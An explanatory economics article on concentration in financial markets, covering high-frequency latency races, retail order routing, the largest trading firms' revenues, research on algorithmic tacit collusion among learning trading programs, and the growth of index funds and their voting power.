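Suppose a market maker is offering a share at $20.04 when a sudden move in the price of a futures contract makes the share worth $20.07. Its program sends a message to cancel the offer just as other firms' programs send messages to buy. The exchange handles messages one at a time in the order they arrive, so if a buyer's message gets there first, the buyer gains three cents a share and the market maker loses three. Economists call this latency arbitrage, where latency is the delay before a firm can react.

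Budish, Cramton and Shim explained in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* why adding fast firms might widen spreads. If six firms are equally fast and one has posted the offer, it has a one-in-six chance of cancelling in time. Its expected loss in the example is five sixths of three cents, or 2.5 cents a share. With only two fast firms, the expected loss would be 1.5 cents. Market makers recover these losses through wider spreads, which other investors pay. The firms would all save money if none spent anything on speed, but any firm that stopped spending on its own would lose its races. Budish and his co-authors proposed that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and fill them together at a single price. A firm that was a millionth of a second faster would then gain almost nothing, and firms would have to compete on price.

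These races are hard to measure because exchanges normally publish completed trades and current offers, which leave out the firms that arrived too late. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses the London Stock Exchange's records of every message, including failed attempts to buy or cancel. According to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, the sample was 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in autumn 2015 and covered the companies in the FTSE 350, an index of large and medium-sized British shares.

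Shares in each of the hundred largest companies had about one race a minute, or roughly 500 in London's eight-and-a-half-hour trading day. Races most often lasted between five and ten millionths of a second, and they made up about a fifth of trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and more than 80% of the losses. Other firms rarely lost a race by a small margin, because they were rarely close enough to take part.

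The average race was worth about half a tick, where a tick is the smallest amount by which a price can change. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that races cost investors about 0.5 basis points of the value traded, or 0.005%. That is five pence for a person who buys £1,000 of shares and £5,000 for a pension fund that buys £100 million. But races accounted for about a third of the effective spread, which is what investors pay to trade at once, measured from the midpoint between the best prices. A market design that eliminated races would reduce the cost of trading by an estimated 17%, so spreads can be wider than they need to be even if they are far narrower than in the days of the specialists.

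A race between trading firms in London lasts millionths of a second, but firms that win races can keep their advantage for years. In *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2019) studied high-frequency firms that traded shares in large Swedish companies from 2010 to 2014. They inferred each firm's speed from how quickly it could follow one trade with another in the same share. A firm's performance depended on its speed relative to its rivals. If the fastest firm reacts in ten millionths of a second and the next in twelve, and both become ten times faster, the fastest firm still wins most races.

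Fast firms might also be better managed, which would make speed look more valuable than it is. *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* addressed this by examining upgrades to colocation, a service that lets a firm keep its computers beside the exchange's. Firms that moved up the speed ranking after an upgrade went on to perform better. An earlier version of the paper reported that revenue and trading volume were highly concentrated and did not become less concentrated over the five years studied. New firms were typically slower, earned less and were more likely to leave. The five years of data show that high profits don't quickly attract successful rivals, but they can't rule out a slower change.

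Where new firms do stay, other investors seem to benefit. Brogaard and Garriott (2019), in *High-Frequency Trading Competition*, studied Alpha, a new Canadian exchange that 11 high-frequency firms joined over four years. As more of them traded there, Alpha's spreads narrowed until they roughly matched those on the much larger Toronto Stock Exchange. Trading costs also fell for other investors. This contradicts the prediction that spreads widen as more high-frequency firms trade.

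The 2014 draft of *High-Frequency Trading Competition* reports that existing firms narrowed their spreads when a new firm mainly posted offers. When the new firm mainly accepted other firms' offers, it took over some of the trades in which existing firms had used better information. New firms also took volume from existing firms, and the available revenue data suggest that they reduced the profits of high-frequency trading. These results show the value of competition on a new exchange that started with few fast firms. They are weaker evidence that a twelfth or twentieth firm would help in a large market, where the London estimates suggest that racing already adds to costs.

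The IMF's ranking of the most active Euronext members is weaker evidence that speed concentrates trading. It covers ten members at a single point in time, so it can't show whether the leaders' share was growing. A member can also be active just because it fills orders for thousands of clients.

AI may not concentrate trading as much as speed did. When firms compete on speed, the second to reach a trade gets nothing, but two firms with different forecasts can both be right and both make money. AI's effect would be closer to that of speed if many firms' models made the same forecast, because the profit would then go to whichever firm traded before the price moved. Cheap AI could therefore make speed more valuable by making forecasts more alike.

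### Why brokers send small investors' orders to a few firms

Most orders from American retail investors never reach an exchange. Their brokers send them to wholesalers, market makers that fill customers' orders from their own holdings. Many wholesalers pay the broker a small amount for each share, known as payment for order flow, which helped brokers stop charging commissions. Not all brokers accept these payments; Fidelity, for instance, does not take them for share orders but still sends many orders to wholesalers.

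Wholesalers want these orders because they carry little adverse selection. A person who buys 50 shares after reading the news seldom knows something the market maker doesn't, and is seldom at the start of a purchase large enough to push the price up. In the earlier example, an informed buyer knew that a share would soon be worth 48 cents more than the midpoint between the best prices. If a market maker charges customers h cents from the midpoint, it earns h on an ordinary order and loses 48 − h on an informed one. When a proportion p of orders are informed, it breaks even if:

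(1 − p) × h = p × (48 − h), which simplifies to h = 48 × p

Suppose that 1% of retail orders and 7% of other orders are informed, and that the two groups are the same size. If all the orders went to one venue, 4% would be informed and everyone would pay 1.92 cents a share. If wholesalers take the retail orders, the break-even charge on those orders falls to 0.48 cents, while the charge on the exchange rises to 3.36 cents.

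A wholesaler could then charge retail customers 1.5 cents a share. That is 1.86 cents less than on the exchange, a saving the industry calls price improvement. In this example, price improvement overstates the benefit because the removal of retail orders has made the exchange more expensive. Compared with a market where all the orders met, retail customers still save, but only 0.42 cents, and pension funds and other large investors pay 1.44 cents more. The wholesaler has 1.02 cents left to share with the broker.

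Wholesaling is highly concentrated. The SEC reported in 2022 that brokers sent more than 90% of retail investors' marketable orders, meaning those that can trade immediately, to six wholesalers. Two of them, Citadel Securities and Virtu, handled about 66% of the shares that wholesalers traded. Even if the two were the same size, they would contribute 33² + 33² = 2,178 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of firms' squared market shares. American merger guidelines count any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

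Concentration could reflect better service, since a large wholesaler can match more buyers with sellers and divide its technology costs among more orders. It could also let wholesalers keep more of the spread. Hu and Murphy, in *Competition for Retail Order Flow and Market Quality*, found that trading was more expensive in shares where fewer wholesalers handled the retail orders. This link can be hard to interpret because shares that are difficult to trade may have both wider spreads and fewer willing wholesalers.

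Schwarz, Barber and three co-authors avoided part of this difficulty by placing the orders themselves. For *The 'Actual Retail Price' of Equity Trades*, they sent about 85,000 market orders, which accept the best price available, through six brokerage accounts. They placed identical orders in different accounts at the same time, so differences in price could not come from differences in the orders. Excluding commissions, the average cost of buying and then selling ranged from 0.07% at the best account to 0.46% at the worst, or from 70 cents to $4.60 on $1,000 of shares.

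The same wholesalers gave different brokers different prices for the same trade. Payment for order flow did not explain the gap, since brokers that received more of it did not consistently get worse prices. A ban on the payments might therefore do little for the customers who get the worst prices. The experiment compared brokers with one another, so it cannot show what those customers would have paid if all retail orders had gone to exchanges.

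### The SEC's plan to auction retail orders

In December 2022 the SEC proposed making wholesalers compete for individual retail orders. A wholesaler could fill most small retail orders itself only after they had gone through an open auction lasting 100 to 300 milliseconds, in which other market makers and large investors could bid. A pension fund selling a share that an individual wanted to buy might then trade with that person at the midpoint, saving both of them money. The SEC estimated that retail investors lost about $1.5 billion a year because wholesalers faced too little competition for each order.

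Wholesalers and many brokers answered that wholesalers already compete for thousands of orders at a time. A broker compares the prices its customers received from each wholesaler and sends more orders to those that gave better prices. In exchange for this steady business, a wholesaler fills easy orders along with difficult ones, such as orders for small companies' shares in turbulent markets. If auctions took away the easy orders, perhaps nobody would want to fill the difficult ones.

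Ernst, Spatt and Sun formally model part of this objection in *Would Order-by-Order Auctions Be Competitive?* The winner of an auction tends to be the bidder most optimistic about the share's value, and is often too optimistic. Bidders who know about this problem, called the winner's curse, protect themselves by offering worse prices. In the model, auctions send each order to the firm best placed to fill it, but could still leave retail investors worse off, particularly in shares that trade rarely. The risk is much smaller for shares in the largest companies, because many firms know roughly what those shares are worth at any moment, so a trial limited to them would have tested the SEC's argument where it was strongest.

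No such trial took place. In June 2025, under new leadership, the SEC withdrew the proposal together with 13 others. The European Union instead banned payment for order flow in 2024, but let countries where the practice already existed allow it until June 2026.

### How large the biggest trading firms are now

Jane Street, a private American trading firm with about 3,500 employees, made $39.6 billion in trading revenue in 2025, more than any Wall Street bank. Sen (2026) reported this figure and those of its closest rivals for Reuters. Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026) gives estimates of industry-wide trading revenue by the research company Crisil Coalition Greenwich, at $114 billion for non-bank firms and $260.7 billion for banks. The shares in the table are each firm's revenue divided by these totals. They are approximate because the company figures come from unnamed people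 and Crisil may count revenue slightly differently.

| Firm | Trading revenue, 2025 | Share of non-bank revenue | Share of non-bank and bank revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | $39.6 billion | 35% | 11% |
| Hudson River Trading | $12.3 billion | 11% | 3% |
| Citadel Securities | $12.2 billion | 11% | 3% |
| JPMorgan (bank) | $35.8 billion | – | 10% |

The three firms took about 56% of non-bank revenue and contribute about 1,400 points to that group's HHI. If the market includes the banks, their share falls to 17% and their contribution to about 130 points. Measured concentration therefore depends heavily on whether Jane Street is counted as a competitor of JPMorgan. The two compete in many bonds and exchange-traded funds, but in millisecond share trading Jane Street's rivals are mostly other specialist firms.

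Non-bank revenue rose 45% in 2025 and bank revenue rose 13%, raising the non-bank share of the combined total from roughly 25% to 30%. Citadel Securities had a record year, with revenue up 25%, but its share of non-bank revenue fell from about 12% to 11%.

Results in 2026 have been larger again. Jane Street took in $16.1 billion in the first quarter, according to Sen, more than Citadel Securities took in during all of 2025. Citadel Securities then had record trading revenue of $7.3 billion in the second quarter, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel Securities posts record $7.3bn trading revenue*. Its revenue for the first nine months passed $15 billion, according to Sing Tao Daily (星島日報) in *城堡證券淨交易收入 前三季超過150億元* (2026), though it took in less than half as much in the third quarter as in the second.

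Large positions can also bring large losses. Sen (2026) reports that Jane Street lost $15 billion in July 2026 through its exposure to Situational Awareness, an AI-focused hedge fund. Even so, the firm's revenue for the year had passed $40 billion by mid-August. In an internal note quoted by Fortune (2026), a partner wrote that the firm had closed much of the risk in the areas where it had lost money and reduced its risk-taking elsewhere.

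Most of this money does not come from the spread that ordinary investors pay. Crisil attributed $30.2 billion of the non-bank firms' 2025 revenue to market making and $84.3 billion to trading and investing with their own capital. Jane Street's revenue alone exceeded the market-making figure. It included gains on stakes in private companies such as the AI developer Anthropic, which did not come from people trading shares that year. It also included profits from India, which supplied more than a tenth of the firm's trading revenue in 2024 but only 3% in the first half of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street's India Revenue Shrank Before SEBI Trading Ban* (2025).

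Speed races are too small to explain revenue on this scale. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races in the world's share markets are worth about $5 billion a year in total, an eighth of Jane Street's revenue in 2025. Retail orders don't explain it either. Virtu, one of the two largest wholesalers, earned $637 million from market making in the first quarter of 2026, according to TradeInformer's *Virtu Financial Q1 net income surges 83%* (2026). Jane Street's revenue in the same quarter was about 25 times as large.

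Capital is a more likely explanation. Jane Street trades with its own money, and Sen reported that this lets it take larger positions and hold them until they pay off. Part of the firm works like a hedge fund and holds positions for weeks or months, when a good forecast matters far more than a fast connection. Profits that the owners leave in the business add to its trading capital. Hudson River Trading had built up about $20 billion of trading capital by the end of March 2026, according to Hedgeweek (2026). A new firm with equally good models but a hundredth of the money could not take positions of the same size. Crisil's analysts were unsure whether the recent revenue marked a lasting change or the peak of an unusually good period, since turbulent markets and rising AI shares had helped all the large firms.

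## Could AI traders keep profits high without agreeing to?

Competition between well-informed traders normally reduces their profits, because each one's trades push the price to reflect information the others also have. Some economists fear that AI traders could stop competing without anyone telling them to. If trading programs learn by trial and error that they all earn more when they all trade less aggressively, a few firms could earn close to a cartel's profits, and regulators would find no evidence of an agreement, such as phone calls or an agreed price.

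### Why several informed traders earn less than one

In 1985 the economist Albert Kyle published a model of how someone trades on private information. One trader knows what an asset is worth, while noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. A market maker sees only the total of all orders and raises the price when buying exceeds selling, since some of the buying may come from the informed trader. The informed trader buys less than she otherwise would, because a large order would reveal what she knows and raise the price she pays.

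Suppose a share normally trades at $20, a trader knows it is worth $21, and every 1,000 shares of net buying raise the price by one cent. If she buys 50,000 shares, she pays $20.50 for each and earns $25,000, the most she can earn with any order size. If she buys 80,000, she pays $20.80 for each and earns only $16,000.

Suppose a second trader has the same information. When either buys more, the price rises for both, but each considers only her own cost. They buy 33,333 shares each and together earn less than one trader would alone. In general, each of N competing traders buys D/((N + 1) × λ) shares, where D is the gap between the share's value and its usual price and λ is the rise in price per share bought.

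| Informed traders | Shares each buys | Price | Combined profit | Extra profit if they acted as one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | $20.50 | $25,000 | – |
| 2 | 33,333 | $20.67 | $22,222 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 20,000 | $20.80 | $16,000 | 56% |
| 9 | 10,000 | $20.90 | $9,000 | 178% |

With λ fixed, as in the table, nine traders together earn 64% less than one trader. If the market maker adjusts λ, as in Kyle's model, they earn 40% less.

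Two traders could restore the full $25,000 by agreeing to buy 25,000 shares each, but the agreement would be fragile. If one keeps to it, the other earns the most by buying 37,500 shares, which makes her $14,062 and leaves her partner with $9,375. A cartel needs a way to detect cheating and respond to it, but on an anonymous exchange its members see only the price.

### A simulated market of learning programs

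To see whether programs could solve this problem unaided, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, extended Kyle's model and replaced the informed traders with programs that use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table with an estimate for every action in every situation. The estimate is the total profit the program can expect if it takes that action now and the best available actions afterwards. After each trade, the program updates one entry:

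new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just made + ρ × best estimate in the next situation)

Here α is the weight on the newest result, 0.01 in the main experiments, and ρ is the weight on future profits, 0.95. If the old estimate is 1,000, the program has just made 60, and the highest estimate in the next situation is also 1,000, the new estimate is 990 + 0.01 × (60 + 950) = 1,000.1. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It sometimes takes a random action to test options it would otherwise ignore, but does so less often as training goes on.

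Each period of the simulation brings a new asset that expires when the period ends, like an option on its last day. Two programs see its value before they trade. There are also noise traders and a market maker, who tries both to set accurate prices and to avoid holding much of the asset. Another group of investors buys when the price is below the asset's long-run average value and sells when it is above, regardless of news. They could be individuals who trade on price charts, or pension funds that buy more of a hedge when it is cheap. The paper calls them "information-insensitive", but "contrarian" is a shorter name.

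Each program receives the current asset's value and the previous asset's value and price. It has no access to the other program's orders and can't send it messages. It chooses among 15 order sizes, which range from slightly below a cartel member's order to slightly above a competitor's. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times, continuing each run until neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods.

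They measured the result with a collusion score:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. With many contrarian investors and little noise trading, the score averaged about 0.75. The programs' profits were still only about 10% above the competitive level, because even a perfect two-member cartel would earn just 12.5% more than two competitors.

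The score also rises quickly when traders buy slightly less. In the share example, each trader would reach 0.75 by buying 29,167 shares instead of 33,333. By the same formulas, two programs that picked at random from the 15 order sizes would score about 0.68. So the score alone can't show that the programs learned to hold back. Better evidence comes from what happened when the researchers interfered with them.

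### Retaliation in quiet markets

Early in training, both programs choose mostly at random. Large orders earn the most against a rival that trades at random, so both programs come to favour them. As random choices become rarer, both place large orders, the price moves close to the asset's value and profits drop. The programs' estimates of what large orders earn then fall over many periods.

Eventually, in periods that follow a modest price move, the estimates for large orders fall below those for small ones, and both programs switch to small orders. These cause another modest move, so the next period begins in the same situation and small orders keep earning good profits. After a big price move, large orders still have the highest estimate. If one program breaks the pattern with a large order, it causes a big move, so both trade heavily in the next period and earn less. This deters large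 orders much as a threat would, although neither program has any concept of a rival or a punishment. Economists call the pattern a price-trigger strategy, and Green and Porter described a version for rational firms in 1984.

When the researchers forced one program to place a large order, it earned more and the other lost money. In the following period both traded aggressively and both lost. The response was much weaker a period later. When the researchers added unexpected noise orders, those equal to 0.25% of a program's usual order caused no reaction, while those equal to 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off bursts of heavy trading of about the same size. When they hid the previous price from the programs, the collusion score fell to zero. This is the strongest evidence that the programs had learned to use the price to restrain each other's trading.

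### Shared timidity in noisy markets

When noise trading is heavy, the previous price is a poor guide to what the other program did, so retaliation doesn't develop. Profits still stayed above the competitive level because both programs made the same mistake.

Suppose a program places a large buy order just as noise traders also buy heavily. The price jumps, the program loses a lot, and its estimate of the profit from large orders drops sharply. It then avoids large orders, so it seldom gets the results that would correct the estimate. If the noise traders happen to sell instead, the program makes a large profit and its estimate becomes too high. It keeps placing large orders, and ordinary results bring the estimate back down. Estimates that are too low therefore last longer than estimates that are too high. This affects large orders most because their profits vary most. Both programs end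 up placing smaller orders, and each benefits because the other does so.

Here too the researchers forced one program to place a large order. It earned more at the other's expense, but the other didn't respond, and the first program went back to small orders in the next period. Only its own faulty estimate was deterring it from large orders. Dou and Goldstein call collusion through retaliation "artificial intelligence" and collusion through timidity "artificial stupidity".

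The informed programs also traded timidly when there were few contrarian investors, whatever the level of noise. The market maker then set prices mainly by inferring the asset's value from the orders, so the programs had to trade lightly to avoid revealing their information, and the price again reflected mostly noise.

Better learning makes trading programs less timid. In a March 2025 draft, Dou and colleagues varied α, the weight each program gave its newest result. In the noisy market, programs with the smallest weight learned most accurately and had collusion scores of 0.1 to 0.2, compared with 0.8 to 0.9 for those with the largest weight. Programs that could see a longer history of prices and orders colluded more strongly and earned more, so retaliation may become stronger as programs improve.

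### Who pays, and whether more traders help

The table shows average gains and losses per period, in the simulation's arbitrary units. Market makers roughly broke even in every case.

| Simulated market | What kept profits high | Each of the two programs | Contrarian investors | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many contrarians, little noise | Retaliation | +54 | −108 | about 0 |
| Many contrarians, heavy noise | Timidity | +54 | −88 | −20 |
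| Many contrarians, extreme noise | Timidity | +54.5 | +16 | −125 |
| Few contrarians | Timidity | +0.54 | about 0 | −1.08 |

Most of these losses come from trading with someone better informed, not from collusion. If profits in the quiet market were 10% above the competitive level, contrarian investors would have lost about 98 to two programs that competed and 108 to two that held back, so collusion would account for only about 10 of the 108. Contrarians made money in the noisiest market, because noise traders' large orders pushed prices far enough for contrarians to profit too.

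In Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, an interview with Dou and Goldstein, Goldstein suggests that regulators could use such results to decide which investors most need protection. That would be difficult in practice because the same person may be both a contrarian and a noise trader within one month. In the model, they are a contrarian when they buy a stock because its chart makes it look cheap, and a noise trader when they sell to pay for a new roof.

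The July 2025 version also varied the number of AI traders from two to nine. In the noisy market, the collusion score fell as traders joined. In the quiet market, it fell once there were at least four. Prices also became more informative and trading became easier. This supports the view that concentration among trading firms makes collusion more likely. However, a lower score doesn't necessarily mean less extra profit, because collusion raises profits more when more traders would otherwise be competing. With nine traders, a score of 0.1 would mean profits 18% above the competitive level, compared with about 10% for two traders with a score of 0.75.

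### One program with better information

A shortage of competitors could also distort prices without collusion. The IMF describes a simulation by Fan, Pelger and Yu in which the traders used deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network replaces the table of estimates. Pelger also advised the IMF on the chapter that describes it. One program had information that the others lacked and controlled an eighth of the market's buying power. The researchers varied the number of uninformed programs, which split the rest equally and learned from one another's actions.

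The informed program was most likely to start self-reinforcing price trends that grew into small bubbles when there were only two uninformed programs. With more uninformed programs, it had more trouble moving the market, and the price stayed closer to the asset's true value. Its share of buying power never changed, so the difference came from how many programs split the rest. The IMF concludes that manipulation is more likely when there are few players and one algorithm has better information or a faster connection.

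### Is this collusion?

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", which he takes to mean secret agreement. He counted 322 uses of the word and its variants in the Wharton paper, though its abstract says that the programs had no agreement, communication or intent.

Dou and colleagues instead define collusion by its results. Traders collude if they earn more than they would in competition and each could gain briefly, at the others' expense, by trading more aggressively. Dou and colleagues accept that timidity may not count as collusion under the definitions in earlier research on pricing programs, which require some kind of punishment. Brown's objection is strongest against timidity, since a trader who places smaller orders after painful losses behaves as many cautious people do. It is weaker against retaliation, where holding back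 is profitable only because both programs respond to big price moves.

Even if Brown is right about the word, other investors still pay the extra cost. But the choice of word affects what regulators can do, because American antitrust enforcement relies on evidence of communication or shared intent, and the simulated programs had neither. Rules for the programs' design would also be hard to write. Limiting a program's memory might prevent retaliation, but according to Dou and colleagues it could also make the programs trade even more timidly.

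Human traders have produced similar patterns. Christie and Schultz reported in 1994 that market makers on the Nasdaq exchange rarely quoted many large companies' shares in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the bid-ask spread at 25 cents or more. They asked whether the market makers had colluded implicitly.

### Would it happen in a real market?

Yang, in a conference discussion of *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, was somewhat reassured that the programs' behaviour closely matched economic theory, because policies based on that theory should remain largely valid. This is a good argument about retaliation, which in theory should disappear when prices are noisy, and did. The match is less informative about timid trading, because the theory allows traders with mistaken beliefs to settle on it at any level of noise. Almost any result between competition and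 a cartel would therefore have fitted.

Yang also doubted that firms train programs for as long as the simulations ran, that they have enough data to do so, and that market conditions stay the same for long enough. The simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. If each period lasted one second, that would take between about three and 8,500 years of American trading hours. If each lasted one millisecond, it would take between less than a day and about eight and a half years. Firms can speed this up by training programs in simulated markets, and Dou and colleagues say that hedge funds often do. But the programs in the study learned together, each adjusting to the other. If two firms trained their programs separately, each in its own simulated market, the programs might not learn compatible strategies.

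The simulated market also made retaliation easier by revealing each asset's true value at the end of every period, which let the programs judge whether the last price had moved too much. This is realistic for an option about to expire, but nobody announces the true value of an ordinary share. Perhaps few trading firms use this kind of learning, as the AFM's findings on Dutch firms suggest. Dou and colleagues see signs that this is changing, including the SEC's approval of a Nasdaq order type that relies on such learning.

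The simulations also kept the number of informed traders fixed, so no new firm could take advantage of the programs' restraint. In the share example, two traders who each buy 29,167 shares are at the halfway point that gives a score of 0.75. A newcomer with the same information would then do best to buy 20,833 shares, earning $4,340. If the first two were competing fully, the newcomer would buy 16,667 and earn $2,778. Restraint thus raises the newcomer's profit by 56%, and each new entrant would make restraint harder to sustain.

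New firms would undo the effect only if they could afford equally good forecasts, and most small firms couldn't afford the expensive AI system in the earlier break-even example. Existing firms could also erode the effect by upgrading their programs. In the March draft, when one program learned more accurately than the other in the noisy market, it earned more than an equal share of a cartel's profits, and when both learned accurately, most of the extra profit disappeared. In a further experiment, the programs chose their own α and tended to settle on the less accurate settings, which earned them more as a group. But a firm's engineers would have good reason to upgrade, because they can see that a better program would win money from the other firm's.

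## What did index funds do to concentration and to small investors?

Long before firms traded on machine-learning forecasts, index funds replaced much of the work of choosing shares with a rule that a computer can follow. They have since concentrated the ownership of companies and made it much cheaper for households to own shares.

### A rule instead of a fund manager

An index is a published list of companies with a weight for each, and an index fund buys their shares in those proportions. Most popular indexes weight companies by market value. If an index contains three companies worth $600 billion, $300 billion and $100 billion, a fund with $10 million puts $6 million, $3 million and $1 million into them. If the first company's shares then rise by 10%, its weight in the index and its share of the fund rise together, so the fund doesn't need to trade. It trades mainly when clients add or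 withdraw money, or when the index provider changes the list.

An index fund needs no analysts to pick shares, but it still has to pay for accounting, audits, directors and client records. The Investment Company Institute, the American fund industry's trade association, reports in *US Fund Expenses and Fees* (2026) that these cost roughly the same whatever the fund's size. If they come to $3 million a year, they equal 3% of assets for a $100 million fund, 0.1% for the average active equity mutual fund ($2.8 billion) and 0.02% for the average index equity mutual fund ($15 billion). A new $100 million fund that charged the going rate for index funds, 0.05%, would take in only $50,000 a year.

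The table combines those fees with figures from the Investment Company Institute's *US-Registered Investment Companies* (2026). Long-term funds are all mutual funds and exchange-traded funds (ETFs) except money market funds.

| | 2010 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average yearly fee, index equity mutual funds | 0.16% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Average yearly fee, active equity mutual funds | 0.96% | 0.71% | 0.64% |
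| Index funds' share of long-term fund assets | 19% | 40% | 52% |
| Five largest fund companies' share of fund assets | 42% | 53% | 58% |

At the 2025 rates, someone with $10,000 pays $5 a year in an index fund and $64 in an active one. If both funds earned 6% a year before fees, the index investor would have about $56,600 after 30 years and the active investor about $47,900. Two funds that track the same index are nearly the same product, so they compete mainly on fees. The cheapest quarter of index equity mutual funds hold 85% of the money.

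Few investors have made up the difference by choosing active managers. Morningstar's *US Active/Passive Barometer* (2026) compares active funds with passive rivals over ten years. Active bond funds had the best record of any group, and only 42% of them succeeded. Arithmetic explains much of this. If index funds hold the whole market in proportion, all other investors together must do the same, so active investors as a group earn the market's return before costs and less after them.

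Size helps an index fund more than it helps an AI trading firm, whose forecasts lose value as rivals copy them. An index fund follows a public rule that still works when others copy it.

### How much of the market index funds own

Index funds held $21.9 trillion in June 2026, or 53.7% of long-term fund assets, according to the Investment Company Institute's *Active and Index Investing, June 2026* (2026). They held 63.8% of the assets in funds that invest in American shares.

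Index funds hold a much smaller share of the American stock market itself, because most shares belong to investors other than funds. Index funds for American shares held 19% of the market's value at the end of 2025, up from 11% in 2015. Almost all of that gain came at the expense of active funds, whose share fell from 18% to 11%. The share held by everybody else, including pension funds, hedge funds and individuals, went from 71% to 69%.

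The official figure leaves out a lot of index investing. A pension fund can copy an index without buying a fund, and some managers who charge for choosing shares stay so close to an index that investors call them closet indexers. Chinco and Sammon estimate the total from the trading that occurs when an index changes. In *The Passive-Ownership Share Is Double What You Think It Is*, a conference discussion of their work, Loualiche (2023) explains that the indexers' money multiplied by the company's index weight should equal the value of the shares they trade. If a company joins an index with a weight of 0.1%, and $500 million more of its shares than usual change hands that day, then investors following that index must have about $500 billion.

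According to the investment firm Apollo (2024), Chinco and Sammon applied this method to five popular indexes and concluded that passive investors owned 33.5% of the American stock market in 2021, compared with an official figure of 16%. The method assumes that the extra trading comes from indexers. Other investors may save large trades for the same day because so many people are buying and selling, which would make the estimate too high.

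*How Competitive Is the Stock Market?* (Haddad, Huebner and Loualiche, 2025) studies how institutions' holdings respond to prices. Counting institutions that hardly respond as passive gives an even larger passive share, 41% in 2020, according to Apollo. The total is harder to establish outside the United States because much index money crosses borders, as *The Global Rise of Index-Based Ownership of Firms* (2026) points out.

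### Three managers and a quarter of the votes

The five largest fund companies managed 35% of American fund assets in 2005 and 58% in 2025. The share managed by companies ranked 11th to 25th fell from 21% to 14%. Over the past decade, 408 fund companies entered the market and 515 left. The Investment Company Institute attributes the rise in concentration partly to index funds, whose assets are mostly with the largest companies, and partly to money flowing into bond funds, which small companies are less likely to offer.

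BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street dominate index investing. *The Specter of the Giant Three* (Bebchuk and Hirst, 2019) found that their average combined stake in the large American companies of the S&P 500 rose from 5.2% in 1998 to 20.5% in 2017. The three managers cast about 25% of the votes at these companies because many other shareholders don't vote.

Bebchuk and Hirst extended the trend and forecast that the three would cast about a third of the votes by 2028 and about 40% by 2038. John Coates of Harvard Law School had warned in *The Problem of Twelve* (2018) that about twelve people might soon have practical power over most American public companies.

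The three managers' voting power may be growing more slowly than forecast. A later paper by Bebchuk and Hirst put the managers' median stake in S&P 500 companies at 21.9% at the end of 2021, with 24.9% of the votes. A median isn't directly comparable with the earlier average, but the figures suggest little change in voting power over four years. Index funds' share of the American market rose by two percentage points between 2021 and 2025, compared with four points between 2017 and 2021. These percentages exclude the accounts that the managers run for pension funds, so they are only a rough guide.

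The fund managers have mostly voted with company management. American funds of all kinds backed 92% of management's proposals in the year to June 2025, according to the Investment Company Institute, though 84% of those proposals were uncontested director elections and auditor approvals. The funds backed 25% of shareholder proposals, including 15% of those on social and environmental matters and 48% of those on shareholder rights and takeover defences.

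Bebchuk and Hirst worry more about this deference than about managers telling companies what to do. If an index manager held 8% of a $10 billion company and raised the company's value by 1% by pressing for a better board, the manager's clients would gain $8 million. At a fee of 0.05%, the manager would earn an extra $4,000 a year, less than the cost of the meetings. Rivals that track the same index would benefit without paying anything. Low fees are good for savers, but they leave little money for overseeing companies.

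In 2022, BlackRock began letting some large clients decide how to vote their share of its index holdings, and Vanguard and State Street have since offered individual investors in some funds a choice over how their shares are voted. These programs reduce the managers' power only to the extent that clients use them. Individuals usually choose from a few voting policies rather than voting company by company. Some of the policies come from ISS and Glass Lewis, the two main firms that advise shareholders on votes, so some of the managers' power could pass to those firms.

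### Do shared owners make companies compete less?

An investor who owns shares in every airline has little to gain when one airline takes passengers from another by cutting fares. Economists call owning shares in competing companies common ownership, and some fear it weakens competition even if the owners never ask for higher prices.

José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu tested the idea on American air routes in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018). They used a modified Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) with an added term for overlapping owners. Fares rose on routes where that term rose, and the researchers estimated that common ownership made tickets 3% to 7% more expensive. Because investors might buy more airline shares when fares are about to rise, they also looked at BlackRock's purchase of Barclays Global Investors in 2009, which increased the overlap on some routes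 more than on others for reasons unrelated to fares.

Critics focused on how the added term mixes ownership with the airlines' market shares on each route. In a 2022 reply, Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone separated the two and found that the link with fares came from the market shares. This is a serious problem because fares and market shares influence each other. An airline that raises its fares loses passengers, whoever owns it.

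It is also unclear how the owners would affect fares. An index manager that earns only $4,000 from improving a company has just as little reason to press an airline to charge more. Defenders of the theory answer that fares can rise simply because shareholders with stakes in every airline don't push executives to win passengers from rivals, as a shareholder in only one airline would. That is plausible, but the airline data are inconclusive. The case that index funds have concentrated shareholder votes is much stronger than the case that they have raised prices for consumers.

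### How index money can lift the largest companies most

*Passive Investing and the Rise of Mega-Firms* (Jiang, Vayanos and Zheng, 2025) shows why money flowing into index funds can raise the share prices of the largest companies by a greater percentage than those of smaller ones, even though an index fund puts ten times as much money into a company worth ten times as much.

Suppose demand from individual investors has made a very large company's shares expensive. Some hedge funds think the company is overpriced and sell it short, meaning that they borrow shares, sell them and hope to buy them back for less. Some clients then move their money from these hedge funds to an index fund, which buys the company's shares. Somebody has to sell those shares, and the remaining hedge funds do so by increasing their short positions.

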